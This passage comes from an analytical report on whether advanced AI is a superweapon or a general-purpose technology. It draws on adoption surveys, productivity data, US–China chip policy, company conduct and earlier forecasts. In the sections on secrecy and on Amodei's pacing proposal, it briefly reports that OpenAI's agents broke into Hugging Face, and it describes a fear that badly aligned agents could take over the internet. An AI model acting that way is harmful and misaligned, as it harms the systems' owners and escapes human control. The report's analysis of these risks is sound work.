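Governments have reasons to hide both successes and failures. A navy that learned to track enemy submarines would keep it secret so that the enemy didn't change how it hid them. Armed forces also publish totals of targets hit more readily than error rates. The US public may be learning less than before. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reports that experts want the Pentagon's renamed AI office to release more information, as its predecessor did.

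The use of AI for targeting is publicly known and not limited to the United States. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, notes that the armed forces of China, Russia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom use it too. An increase in strikes or users would therefore not be enough to show whether advanced AI is a superweapon or a general-purpose technology. The observations in the table would be more informative.

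| Where to look | Would favour the superweapon picture | Would favour the general-purpose technology picture |
|---|---|---|
| Exercises | A force with the newest model repeatedly defeats an equally trained and equipped force whose model is six months older | Training and data connections explain most of the difference, and changing the model matters little |
| Procurement | AI takes complex new weapons from design to service within months, or nuclear powers urgently rebuild their deterrents because of a rival's AI | Most money goes to training, secure computing and supply chains, and buyers can switch between several models |
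| War | The leader finds and destroys nearly all of a rival's hidden launchers within hours | Both sides adapt within months, and shortages of weapons and trained people limit what AI can achieve |

Commanders could come closest to a controlled experiment by running an exercise in which two equally trained teams have the same sensors and weapons but different models, then swapping the models and repeating it. The Pentagon's switch from Claude was a natural opportunity for such a comparison, but any results remain secret.

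Procurement is easier to observe from outside, because new submarines, missile bases and large orders for interceptors are hard to hide. A rush to protect nuclear forces would suggest that a government had learned something about a rival's AI. This would be only moderate evidence, because the government might be reacting to a rumour or to its rival's ordinary missiles.

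## Economic statistics on how fast AI spreads

If AI is a general-purpose technology, a country's power will depend on how thoroughly its whole economy uses it. There are many figures on the spread of AI, but people often confuse four stages: access, use, reorganization and measured output. People have access to AI once they can get a useful product at a price they can afford, whether or not they use it. Firms reorganize when they change jobs, procedures and staffing to suit AI. Measured output is what national statistics record, above all how much an economy produces per hour of work. Access can come within months of a product's release, while an effect on output may take many years.

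### Access and use

In September 2026 OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users, up from just over 800 million a year earlier. Alphabet, Google's parent company, said in October that the Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million. Many people use both products, so the totals overlap, and neither separates work from personal use. Anthropic (2026) found in the June edition of its Economic Index, a recurring study of how people use Claude, that about 35% of conversations were personal on weekdays and just under half were at weekends.

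The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* tabulates the results for all employers. The share that said they had used AI rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 25.0% on 1 November 2026. Growth sped up over that period, from 2.5 percentage points in the 22 weeks to 19 April to 4.8 points in the next 24 weeks. At the later pace, about 10 points a year, half of American firms would use AI by the spring of 2029.

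Two changes of wording complicate longer comparisons. According to Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026), the share rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025, while the question covered only the production of goods and services. The Bureau then asked about any business function, and the figure jumped to about 18%. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) notes that in October 2026 an executive order led the Bureau to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The share fell from 24.6% to 24.2% and then rose to 25.0%, so the new name probably made little difference.

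Firms used to overestimate how soon they would adopt AI. TechInformed reports that in the third quarter of 2023 they expected the share of users to grow by more than a quarter within six months, but it grew by 14%. By early 2025 their plans were about right, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). More recently they have underestimated their adoption. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) found that 20 to 23% of businesses surveyed between December and May expected to be using AI within six months, and by November 25% were using it.

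Other surveys give much higher figures. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, weights firms by number of employees. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares surveys of firms and individuals. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares the Census figures with those of the consultancy McKinsey and the business payments company Ramp.

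| Source | Share using AI | Period | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census survey, from Kent Applied | 25.0% | Two weeks to 1 November 2026 | Each firm with employees counts once |
| *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* | 32% | November 2025 to January 2026 | Firms count in proportion to their employees |
| Allen | about 41% | November 2025 | People who use generative AI for work |
| Ramp, from Benaich | 55.9% | September 2026 | Firms in Ramp's data that paid for AI that month |
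| Yotzov and colleagues | 69% | Published February 2026 | Firms whose executives say they actively use AI |
| McKinsey, from Benaich | nearly 90% | May to June 2026 | Organisations in 97 countries, many of them large |

Most of the disagreement comes from whom the researchers counted. The typical American firm is tiny, and small firms use AI less. Across six surveys to early October, an average of 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23.3% of those with one to four. More than a third of McKinsey's respondents work for organisations with revenue above $1 billion. Ramp's customers are not a random sample of firms either, and FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) notes that Ramp's index misses free tools and AI features built into other software. The figure weighted by employment is probably the most useful for the economy as a whole, but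 it is almost a year old.

All of these measures count even light use as adoption. More than two-thirds of the executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI regularly, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, less than 4% of a 40-hour week. Similarly, Narayanan reports in his slides that about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours. He estimates that this use raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI made those hours about 25% more productive.

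Hours of use are becoming a worse measure, because an agent can work while its user does something else. Anthropic found that a blog post typically took 13 rounds of conversation in its chat products but a single instruction in Claude Code, its product for programmers. A person who spends one hour a week instructing agents may now get more done with AI than someone who spent five hours a week chatting with it in 2024.

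### Reorganized work

No official statistic directly measures how far firms have reorganized. The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, a very unusual company. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Staff produced more code, closed more sales and processed more contracts per person, and individual employees' output rose as they adopted new tools. Anthropic also hired a smaller share of junior technical staff.

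People's attention then became the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would need half their work week to read everything their agents wrote, so staff began building tools to monitor the agents. Anthropic sells these agents and employs some of the people best able to use them, so its experience is closer to an upper limit than to a forecast for a hospital or a construction company.

Elsewhere there is little sign of reorganization on that scale. PPC Land reports that Claude has performed at least a quarter of the tasks in about 49% of jobs, a share that barely changed in Anthropic's March 2026 study. This figure counts tasks for which somebody has used Claude, so it doesn't show that employers have redesigned the jobs. When the Census Bureau asked businesses between November 2025 and February 2026 how AI had affected their total employment, 95.7% reported no change, 2.3% an increase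 and 2.0% a decrease. The answers were almost the same two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI.

### Output and jobs

American productivity is growing at an ordinary pace. Output per hour rose 2.1% over the full year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is close to the American average since the Second World War. The figure in Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) is an annual rate, equivalent to a rise of about 0.9% in three months. The other three quarters must have averaged an annual rate of about 1.6%.

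AI may still have contributed, since a gain within Narayanan's range would be too small to distinguish from the series' ordinary quarterly swings. But nine in ten executives in the four-country survey reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, slightly less than half a percentage point a year. The 100-fold income gap in Sytsma's model would require a growth advantage of about 26 percentage points a year.

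Growth figures can also mislead, because building data centres adds to GDP before anyone benefits from the AI inside them. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) estimated that American firms spent $490 billion on AI in 2025, but found in May 2026 that the productivity gains needed to justify that spending had not yet appeared across the economy.

The US labour market has an unusual combination of low unemployment and weak hiring. The trade publication HRD America reported that unemployment was only 4.0% in November 2026, but payrolls fell by 6,000. Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) suggests that weak hiring may be limiting productivity growth. Some employers may be hiring less because of AI, but interest rates, trade and uncertainty also affect hiring, and these totals do not show how much each factor contributes.

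Jobs that looked easy to automate have also lasted longer than expected. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years. Ten years later, *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) reported that radiologists' employment and wages were still rising.

Stable employment would be weak evidence against a large economic effect, because the unemployment rate could look normal until quite late in a very large change. Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* models the American economy in 2030. Unemployment in the model stays within its historical range even if AI doubles the rate of growth. Wages and job prospects for knowledge workers suffer only in scenarios where growth is faster than any in economic history.

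### Earlier technologies and the productivity J-curve

Individuals have adopted AI faster than they adopted earlier technologies. Anthropic (2025) notes that the personal computer took about 20 years to reach most American homes after its mass-market launch in 1981, and that the internet took around five years to reach the adoption level that AI reached in two. Electricity took more than 30 years to spread from cities to farms. The difference is smaller at work but still clear. The economist Alan Krueger found that about 25% of American workers used a computer at work in 1984, three years after IBM released its first personal computer. Three years after ChatGPT's release, about 41% of people used generative AI for work.

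The comparison slightly favors AI, which gained its early users partly because computers and the internet had already spread. A factory in 1900 had to buy motors and wiring, and an office in 1984 had to buy computers, but a worker in 2025 could open a chatbot on a computer already on the desk.

The later stages may not go as quickly. The economic historian Paul David found that in 1899, 17 years after the first American central power stations opened, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. They took roughly another two decades to reach half. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with one large motor. The bigger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, which let them arrange the factory around the flow of work. Computers followed a similar course. American productivity growth did not pick up strongly until about 1995, 14 years after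 IBM released its first PC. The same delay after ChatGPT's release in 2022 would put the pick-up in 2036, and half that delay would put it in 2029.

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the resulting pattern the productivity J-curve. A new general-purpose technology has limited use until firms train people, clean up their data and redesign their procedures. This work is an investment, but national statistics mostly don't count it as output. Measured productivity therefore dips, or grows more slowly than it should, while firms pay for the changes. Later it rises quickly, because firms benefit from an investment that the statistics mostly left out.

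Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce 10 units a day. It assigns 10 of them to reorganize the business around AI, so daily output falls from 1,000 units to 900 and measured productivity falls by 10%. When the work is finished, all 100 return to production and make 1,150 units a day. Measured productivity rises 28% from its low point, although the new system is only 15% more productive than the old one. If firms do this at different times, the dip in economy-wide productivity is shallower and longer, and may be impossible to see.

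US productivity shows no obvious dip. That could mean firms are doing little reorganization, or that other sources of growth are masking the dip. If 1% of working time went into unrecorded reorganization, for example, measured productivity would be only about 1% lower than otherwise. Because of the J-curve, today's productivity figures are a poor guide to AI's eventual effect, since ordinary growth could precede either a boom or a disappointment. A fairer test would be to compare, several years later, firms that reorganized early with similar firms that didn't. AI could shorten the delay before productivity gains appear by doing some of the reorganization itself, as seems to have happened at Anthropic.

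### The United States, China and poorer countries

JPMorganChase describes the American strategy as a bet on the most capable models and the Chinese strategy as a bet on using AI widely. China's latest Five-Year Plan aims to integrate "AI+" across the economy, science and government. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 calls for smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to reach a penetration rate of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The plan does not define penetration precisely, so officials will have some freedom to decide whether China has met the targets.

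The closest public measure comes from the China Internet Network Information Center, a state body. It counted 602 million users of generative AI at the end of 2025, or 42.8% of the population, up from 249 million a year earlier. Passing 70% within two years would require a further rise of about 27 points, which looks achievable after a rise of about 25 points in 2025 alone. But this would show only that people use AI, while the plan's larger aim is to change how factories, hospitals and government offices work.

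On these numbers, the share of people who use AI was similar in the two countries at the end of 2025. No survey has used the same question for Chinese and American firms, so a claim that either country leads in business adoption rests mostly on judgement. China's strength in robotics should help it use AI in manufacturing, and it can direct its large state-owned companies to adopt AI. But two Chinese court rulings have held that employers cannot lay people off because of AI, according to JPMorganChase. Such rulings may make firms slower to reorganize, though they could also prevent a backlash that would slow adoption more.

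Poorer countries are further behind. Anthropic found in 2025 that India used Claude 0.27 times as much as its share of the world's working-age population would predict, and Nigeria 0.2 times. In its March 2026 report, Anthropic added up each country's use per person and found that the top 20 countries accounted for 48% of the total, up from 45%. Within the United States, the gap between states was closing, but researchers now estimated that states would reach equal use in five to nine years, rather than the two to five they had estimated earlier.

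Claude usage is a poor measure of AI use worldwide, because Anthropic does not offer Claude in China and many people in poorer countries use free or open-weight models instead. Chinese companies are exporting cheap models and the equipment to run them to much of the developing world. The figures are good evidence that richer places adopt a leading American product sooner, but weaker evidence that poorer countries are falling further behind in AI generally.

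### How late the figures arrive

The Census Bureau publishes its survey results quickly. Those for the two weeks to 4 October came out on 22 October. Quarterly productivity figures take about five weeks, and later revisions often change them. More detailed statistics take much longer. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries News Release*, which compares each industry's output with all its inputs, not just hours worked, gave results for 2025 in November 2026. Newsroom America reports that the Census Bureau released its detailed survey of 350,000 companies, which covers 2024, in the same month.

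The best data available in December 2026 on what companies produced and spent cover a period before DeepSeek-R1 was released and before AI agents were in common use. Data on access and use are available within weeks, but these are the stages of AI's spread from which we can learn least about economic power.

### What the pace of adoption implies

By December 2026, Americans had taken up AI unusually fast and a quarter of American firms were using it, but there was no clear effect on national productivity. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this. Someone who thinks hacking will decide the contest might also expect it, because a government can attack a rival's networks without its own businesses changing how they work.

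Suppose slow change in the economy has a probability of 0.9 if AI is a general-purpose technology and 0.7 if it is a superweapon. The likelihood ratio for the superweapon view is then 0.7 / 0.9, or about 0.78, so observing slow change would lower its probability from 20% to about 16%. The 0.9 and 0.7 are only illustrative, but values that would lower the probability much further are hard to defend.

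The statistics are a better test of the version in which the leader wins by mass-producing drones, interceptors and robots. An effort of that size should show up in investment, electricity use and factory output before the weapons are ready. There is no sign of such an effort yet, since manufacturing productivity grew at an annual rate of only 0.3% in the third quarter of 2026. The warning could still be short. An automated industry that made up 0.1% of the economy and doubled every year would add only 0.1 percentage points to growth in its first year, and few economists would notice. After five years it would equal 3.2% of the original economy.

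Rapid adoption would also be consistent with either view. If many countries could buy or download similar models, AI might raise productivity everywhere and leave the balance of power much as it was, or help the countries with the best-trained workers. But wide use could increase the leader's advantage if the resulting income paid for more compute and better models, as in Sytsma's hardware loop. American firms spent five times as much on AI in 2025 as Chinese firms, which spent $98 billion. Since AI investment exceeded AI revenue in both countries, this gap reflects investors' expectations more than income AI has already produced.

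To distinguish the two cases, economists would have to measure whether productivity rises faster in the leading country than in its followers, and whether the leader invests the extra income in compute. If followers adopted AI equally fast and gained as much from it, that would favour the general-purpose technology view. If the leader's productivity and investment both grew faster than its rivals' for several years, while those rivals had access to similar models, that would show that diffusion itself can produce a lasting lead.

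## What the conduct of governments and AI companies reveals

Governments and AI companies have information that economic statistics and public tests leave out, including unreleased models, internal research records and intelligence reports, and their behaviour may reveal part of what they have learned. Their speeches are poor evidence, because a minister who calls AI the key to world power loses nothing by saying it. Actions that require them to give up money, votes or market share are better evidence, because people seldom make large sacrifices for something they don't believe in.

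A government or company that was convinced of the superweapon picture would probably do most of these things:

- take over the leading laboratories, or guard them like weapons sites
- stop all sales of advanced chips to rivals
- keep its best models secret
- spend as it would in a major war
- threaten or sabotage a rival's project that seemed close to success

### How much an action can prove

The actions of a government or company are evidence of what it believes about AI, and its beliefs are evidence of what AI is, but both inferences are imperfect. Suppose a government convinced that AI is a superweapon has a 60% chance of banning chip sales, and an unconvinced government has a 20% chance of banning them for other reasons. Learning of a ban then triples the odds that the government is convinced.

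But governments can be wrong. Suppose they become convinced that AI is a superweapon in 50% of superweapon worlds and in 30% of general-purpose technology worlds, and that the probability of a ban is 60% if they are convinced and 20% if they are not. The probability of a ban is then 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40 in a superweapon world and 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.32 in a general-purpose technology world. The likelihood ratio is only 1.25, so a ban would raise the probability of a superweapon world from 20% to about 24%.

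If secret information made governments much better judges, so that they became convinced in 80% of worlds where AI is a superweapon and 10% of the others, the ratio would be about 2.2 and the probability would rise to 35%. The value of this evidence therefore depends on how much more insiders know than everyone else.

### Control of the laboratories

The American government has not taken over any leading AI laboratory. In late September 2026, Donald Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The White House was considering whether to make it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Even a binding version would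 resemble bank supervision more than the Manhattan Project.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic came closer to a fight over who controls a laboratory. Anthropic wanted assurances that the armed forces would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* describes the designation as an apparent attempt to punish Anthropic and intimidate other technology firms, and notes that Claude was supporting American operations in Iran at the time.

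In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under another law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The Next Web reported in October that Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case.

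A government that insists on using a technology without restrictions clearly thinks it is important. But if the Pentagon had expected Anthropic to build a decisive weapon, it would have had good reason to force the company to cooperate and little reason to stop buying from it. Dropping a supplier makes more sense when several others sell comparable products. The Pentagon may also have acted out of anger at the company, in which case its decision would be almost no evidence of what officials think of AI.

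China is closer to state control. Segal writes that the Communist Party sets long-term strategy for the technology firms, and that over the past decade China has worked to move civilian technologies to its army faster. This policy is weak evidence that Beijing sees AI as a superweapon, because it began long before the recent advances in AI and also covers other technologies.

### Chip sales

American policy on chips for China has changed direction several times. The table draws on the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the newest rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), and Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

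| Date | American decision | China's access to compute |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First export controls on advanced AI chips | Tighter |
| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule plans worldwide licensing of chips and controls on some model weights | Tighter on paper |
| May 2025 | The new administration announces that it will not enforce that rule | Looser |
| Late 2025 | After a summit with Xi Jinping, Trump says he will allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to approved Chinese customers | Looser |
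| January 2026 | Officials begin to review H200 exports case by case | Looser |
| November 2026 | A new rule restricts Chinese companies' use of American chips in data centres abroad | Tighter |

The US government approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and charged a 25% tariff on chips that passed through the United States. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, so the tariff could have brought in up to about $600 million. Officials who thought the chips were parts of a superweapon would be unlikely to allow their sale in return for tariff revenue. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had argued for the sales. In April he called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*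 (2026). This is an argument for diffusion, though Nvidia also stood to earn billions from the sales.

The November rule looks much more like denial. Chinese companies had been able to rent American chips in other countries, but exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. Going by Nvidia's published specifications, about 760 H200 chips would reach that threshold. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the customer is American-owned. The rule is costly because American chip makers will lose sales.

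The timing, however, suggests that officials were reacting to more than new information about AI. Huang had just resigned amid a scandal over his relationship with the head of a firm under investigation for smuggling Nvidia chips into China. Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026) quotes the Wall Street Journal calling the rule the latest sign of the affair's influence on policy. CBS News' *Trump and Xi are set to meet in China* reports that the Cabinet was divided over how to respond. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which issued the rule, stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it and directed its release (BIS, 2026). The bureau may have said this because it did not want the rule.

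Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced on 17 November that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips to China, but she gave no reason. China had already blocked most of the trade. According to Reuters, about 600,000 H200 chips were stuck in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, although several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

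Epoch AI's estimates imply that Chinese companies openly owned the equivalent of about a million H100 chips at the end of 2025. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would have increased that stock by more than half. Beijing wants to depend less on American technology, and protecting the market for Chinese chips makes sense if the contest will last for decades, but little sense if a lead of a few months could settle it by 2028. Beijing may also distrust American chips, or it may have calculated that 600,000 more would still leave China far behind.

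### Secrecy and theft

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, but it announced the model publicly, and one of those organisations was Google, a direct competitor. By November anyone could buy Claude Fable 5.2, a version of Anthropic's newest model with strong safeguards. Approved security and biomedical organisations could apply for the less restricted Mythos 5.2, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. A company that wants the revenue and is afraid of being blamed for a disaster might sell a dangerous chemical in the same way.

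It is harder to draw conclusions from models that companies keep internal. Anthropic and OpenAI both used unreleased models to find weaknesses in internet cryptography, so both have private systems that can do important work. But companies have to test models before selling them, and outsiders can't distinguish a few months of testing from the first few months of hoarding. If companies began to keep finished models for years when customers would pay for them, that would be clearer evidence of hoarding.

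Anthropic redacted METR's evidence to avoid helping other developers, which showed that it thinks its methods are valuable and that rivals could use them. Both could be true without AI being a superweapon. If anything, the redaction fits the general-purpose technology view better, because that view predicts that knowledge spreads easily, and a company worries most about publishing its methods when it does.

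There is little public evidence on security against theft. OpenAI gave up some progress for security when it restricted work on its Astra model in August. But OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face the month before, so the restrictions may have been a response to the model's behaviour more than to the threat of foreign spies. Anthropic has begun to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. This helps them check its safety work, but it is an odd choice for a company that wants as few people as possible to have access to its secrets.

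Anthropic plans to sell shares to the public through a stock listing, which requires it to publish its finances and risks. The plan doesn't show whether the company expects to gain a decisive lead within a few years, because someone who expected that might refuse to sell any shares or might sell them to pay for compute. A listing doesn't rule out a military role either, since General Dynamics, which builds America's nuclear-armed submarines, is a listed company.

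The American government has relaxed one form of secrecy. According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule deleted the export classification that the Biden administration had created for AI model weights. Officials had already said they would not enforce the old rule, so the deletion changed little in practice. But if they had thought the weights might soon be worth more than a missile design, one would expect them to have kept the category while they wrote a better rule.

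China has moved cautiously in the other direction. On 16 October it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would restrict the deployment of certain models overseas but let foreigners use them through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The draft would also exempt technology that is already public and simplify licensing for open-source exports. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

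Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 19 days after the draft appeared. The Chinese government had the power and an obvious occasion to stop the release, but evidently saw no need to. This is only modest evidence that it doesn't see advanced AI as a superweapon, because a country that is behind gives away little by publishing its models. American laboratories learn only a few techniques from them and lose some customers to cheap Chinese models. If China took the lead and still published its best models, that would be much harder to reconcile with a belief that advanced AI is a superweapon.

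### Public and private spending

The United States government spent roughly $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, according to Segal, while private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, about 33 times as much. The public spending is about 0.01% of American GDP. Even the $490 billion that JPMorganChase estimates American firms spent on AI in 2025 is under 2% of GDP, compared with Sytsma's benchmark of 10% for a wartime effort.

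Low public spending on models and chips is weak evidence of what officials believe about AI. The published figure excludes military and secret budgets, and a government has no reason to pay for data centres that investors are eager to build and that it could take over later. Better evidence would be spending that no investor would take on, such as protecting laboratories against foreign intelligence services or isolating nuclear command networks from anything an AI could reach.

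### Threats and talks

Neither government is publicly known to have threatened to attack the other's AI laboratories or data centres. The absence of reports is better evidence against explicit threats than against covert sabotage, which could stay secret for years. A threat has to reach the other government to work, although it could be delivered privately.

In public, the United States and China have been talking about AI. After a three-day summit in Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

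Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new chip rule took effect. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports an agreement to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability". Scott Bessent, the American Treasury secretary, said the two leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new curbs to test the fragile détente.

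So far these agreements have required almost no concessions from either side. A hotline doesn't limit anyone's models, and a promise to keep humans involved is very hard to check. Governments can also hold talks of this kind while believing that a weapon is decisive. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 and kept building missiles. A verified limit on training runs or compute would be more revealing, because each side would have to give up something it wanted.

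### Amodei's proposal to slow down

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive called on the industry to slow its progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that the attack on Hugging Face had convinced him that a more capable group of agents, just as badly aligned, could cause a catastrophe. He worried that such a group could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

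Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access to their work, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development, and democratic governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first. It released Fable 5.2 about ten weeks after Fable 5.1, though Amodei had said that pacing did not mean halting technical progress.

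When Amodei writes about China, he comes close to treating AI as a superweapon. In a passage quoted in Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026), he writes that projects associated with the Communist Party could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. He therefore wants American companies to slow down by no more than their lead over China. Bauschard objects that Amodei never explains which capabilities China would have to lead in, by how much, or how a better model would give it a fleet of drones without the necessary factories, minerals and trained soldiers.

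Amodei hopes to gain a year or two for safety research, but estimates of the Chinese lag in 2026 range from about two months to about eight. As Gan's model showed, a follower with less to copy might need longer than that to catch up. Still, the lead alone probably can't provide two years, so his plan needs either Chinese cooperation or export controls that slow China down as well. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) supports trying both. It also proposes a legal speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without people setting the pace.

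Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was ahead commercially and preparing to sell shares when Amodei published the first essay. A rule that slows everyone can protect whoever is in front. But Sam Altman and Elon Musk, whose companies would be stuck behind, responded favourably, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that OpenAI wants to pace progress too. They gave up nothing by approving, so their support would mean more if one of them delayed a profitable model as a result.

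### Conduct that is hard to explain

A government that is unsure about AI will tend to choose policies it can reverse. If officials thought there was a one-in-five chance of a superweapon, they might well prefer revocable licences, a draft control list and a voluntary accord that could later become law. Such uncertainty describes both Washington and Beijing better than a firm belief that AI is or isn't a superweapon. It would also make policy inconsistent, even without a scandal or a quarrel between departments, because each new piece of news could change which policy officials prefer.

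Governments and companies can act sincerely and at great expense on a mistaken belief. The United States built the atomic bomb partly because it feared a German one, but the German project turned out to be far from succeeding. AI executives may know more than most people about their own models, but they are not experts on nuclear deterrence or Chinese industry.

Some of the record still fits poorly with each view. If Beijing and Washington were convinced that a short lead would be decisive, Beijing would have taken the 600,000 chips and Washington would never have licensed them for sale. The alternative explanations for these decisions all assume that the two governments cared more about something else, such as industrial policy or tariff revenue, than about a few months of AI progress.

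Amodei's proposed speed limit on AI self-improvement is the hardest to explain if AI is a general-purpose technology. Companies often ask for rules that burden their competitors, but this one would most restrict the company closest to self-improving AI, and Amodei thinks self-improvement has already begun at his own company. The simplest explanation is that he believes the limit is needed. However, his main fear in that proposal is that people will lose control of AI, and he could be right about this even if no country could ever use AI to dominate the others.

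## How predictions from 2023 and 2024 had fared by 2026

People's actions are only indirect evidence of what they believe, but people on both sides also published predictions in 2023 and 2024, many of which could be scored by December 2026. Someone who already knows the outcome can easily pick the predictions that came true, so the choice of predictions matters as much as how they are scored.

### Rules for scoring

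The table scores eight claims from each side. Each claim comes from the forecaster's own writing, has a known date and predicts something an outsider could in principle check. "Open" means it is too early to judge. "Unclear" means the wording or the public evidence is too vague for a verdict.

All the claims for the superweapon picture come from Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. On the other side, Narayanan and Kapoor published "AI scaling myths" in June 2024 and two more essays later that year, one about AI products and one about whether progress was slowing. Ding wrote in 2023 about how slowly general-purpose technologies spread and what he called China's diffusion deficit. A Google engineer's memo, "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI", leaked in May 2023.

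Aschenbrenner usually gave a year for his predictions, while the others seldom did. A claim without a deadline is harder to prove wrong, so counting correct claims would unfairly favor his opponents.

| Claim | Date | Outcome by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner: AI outpaces college graduates by 2025/26 | June 2024 | Expert-level scores on many tests, uneven performance in whole jobs | Right on tests |
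| Aschenbrenner: AGI by 2027 is "strikingly plausible" | June 2024 | A year remains | Open |
| Aschenbrenner: the world invests about $500 billion a year in AI by 2026 | June 2024 | American firms alone spent about $490 billion in 2025 | Right, and early |
| Aschenbrenner: AI brings big technology companies over $100 billion a year by 2025/26 | June 2024 | OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $105 billion in August | Right for the industry, unclear for single companies |
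| Aschenbrenner: key AGI secrets leak to China within 12–24 months | June 2024 | Strong suspicions, no public proof | Unclear |
| Aschenbrenner: a few American laboratories pull far ahead of open models | June 2024 | The best open models are months behind | Wrong |
| Aschenbrenner: a government AGI project is under way by late 2026 to 2028 | June 2024 | No project yet | Open |
| Aschenbrenner: China can compete by outbuilding the US and stealing algorithms | June 2024 | Its models are close, its chip production is far behind | Partly right |
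| Narayanan and Kapoor: scaling alone will not lead to AGI | June 2024 | Larger models and new training methods both contributed | Unclear |
| Narayanan and Kapoor: companies are under strong pressure to make models smaller | June 2024 | Small models do much of the work, but new records cost more | Partly right |
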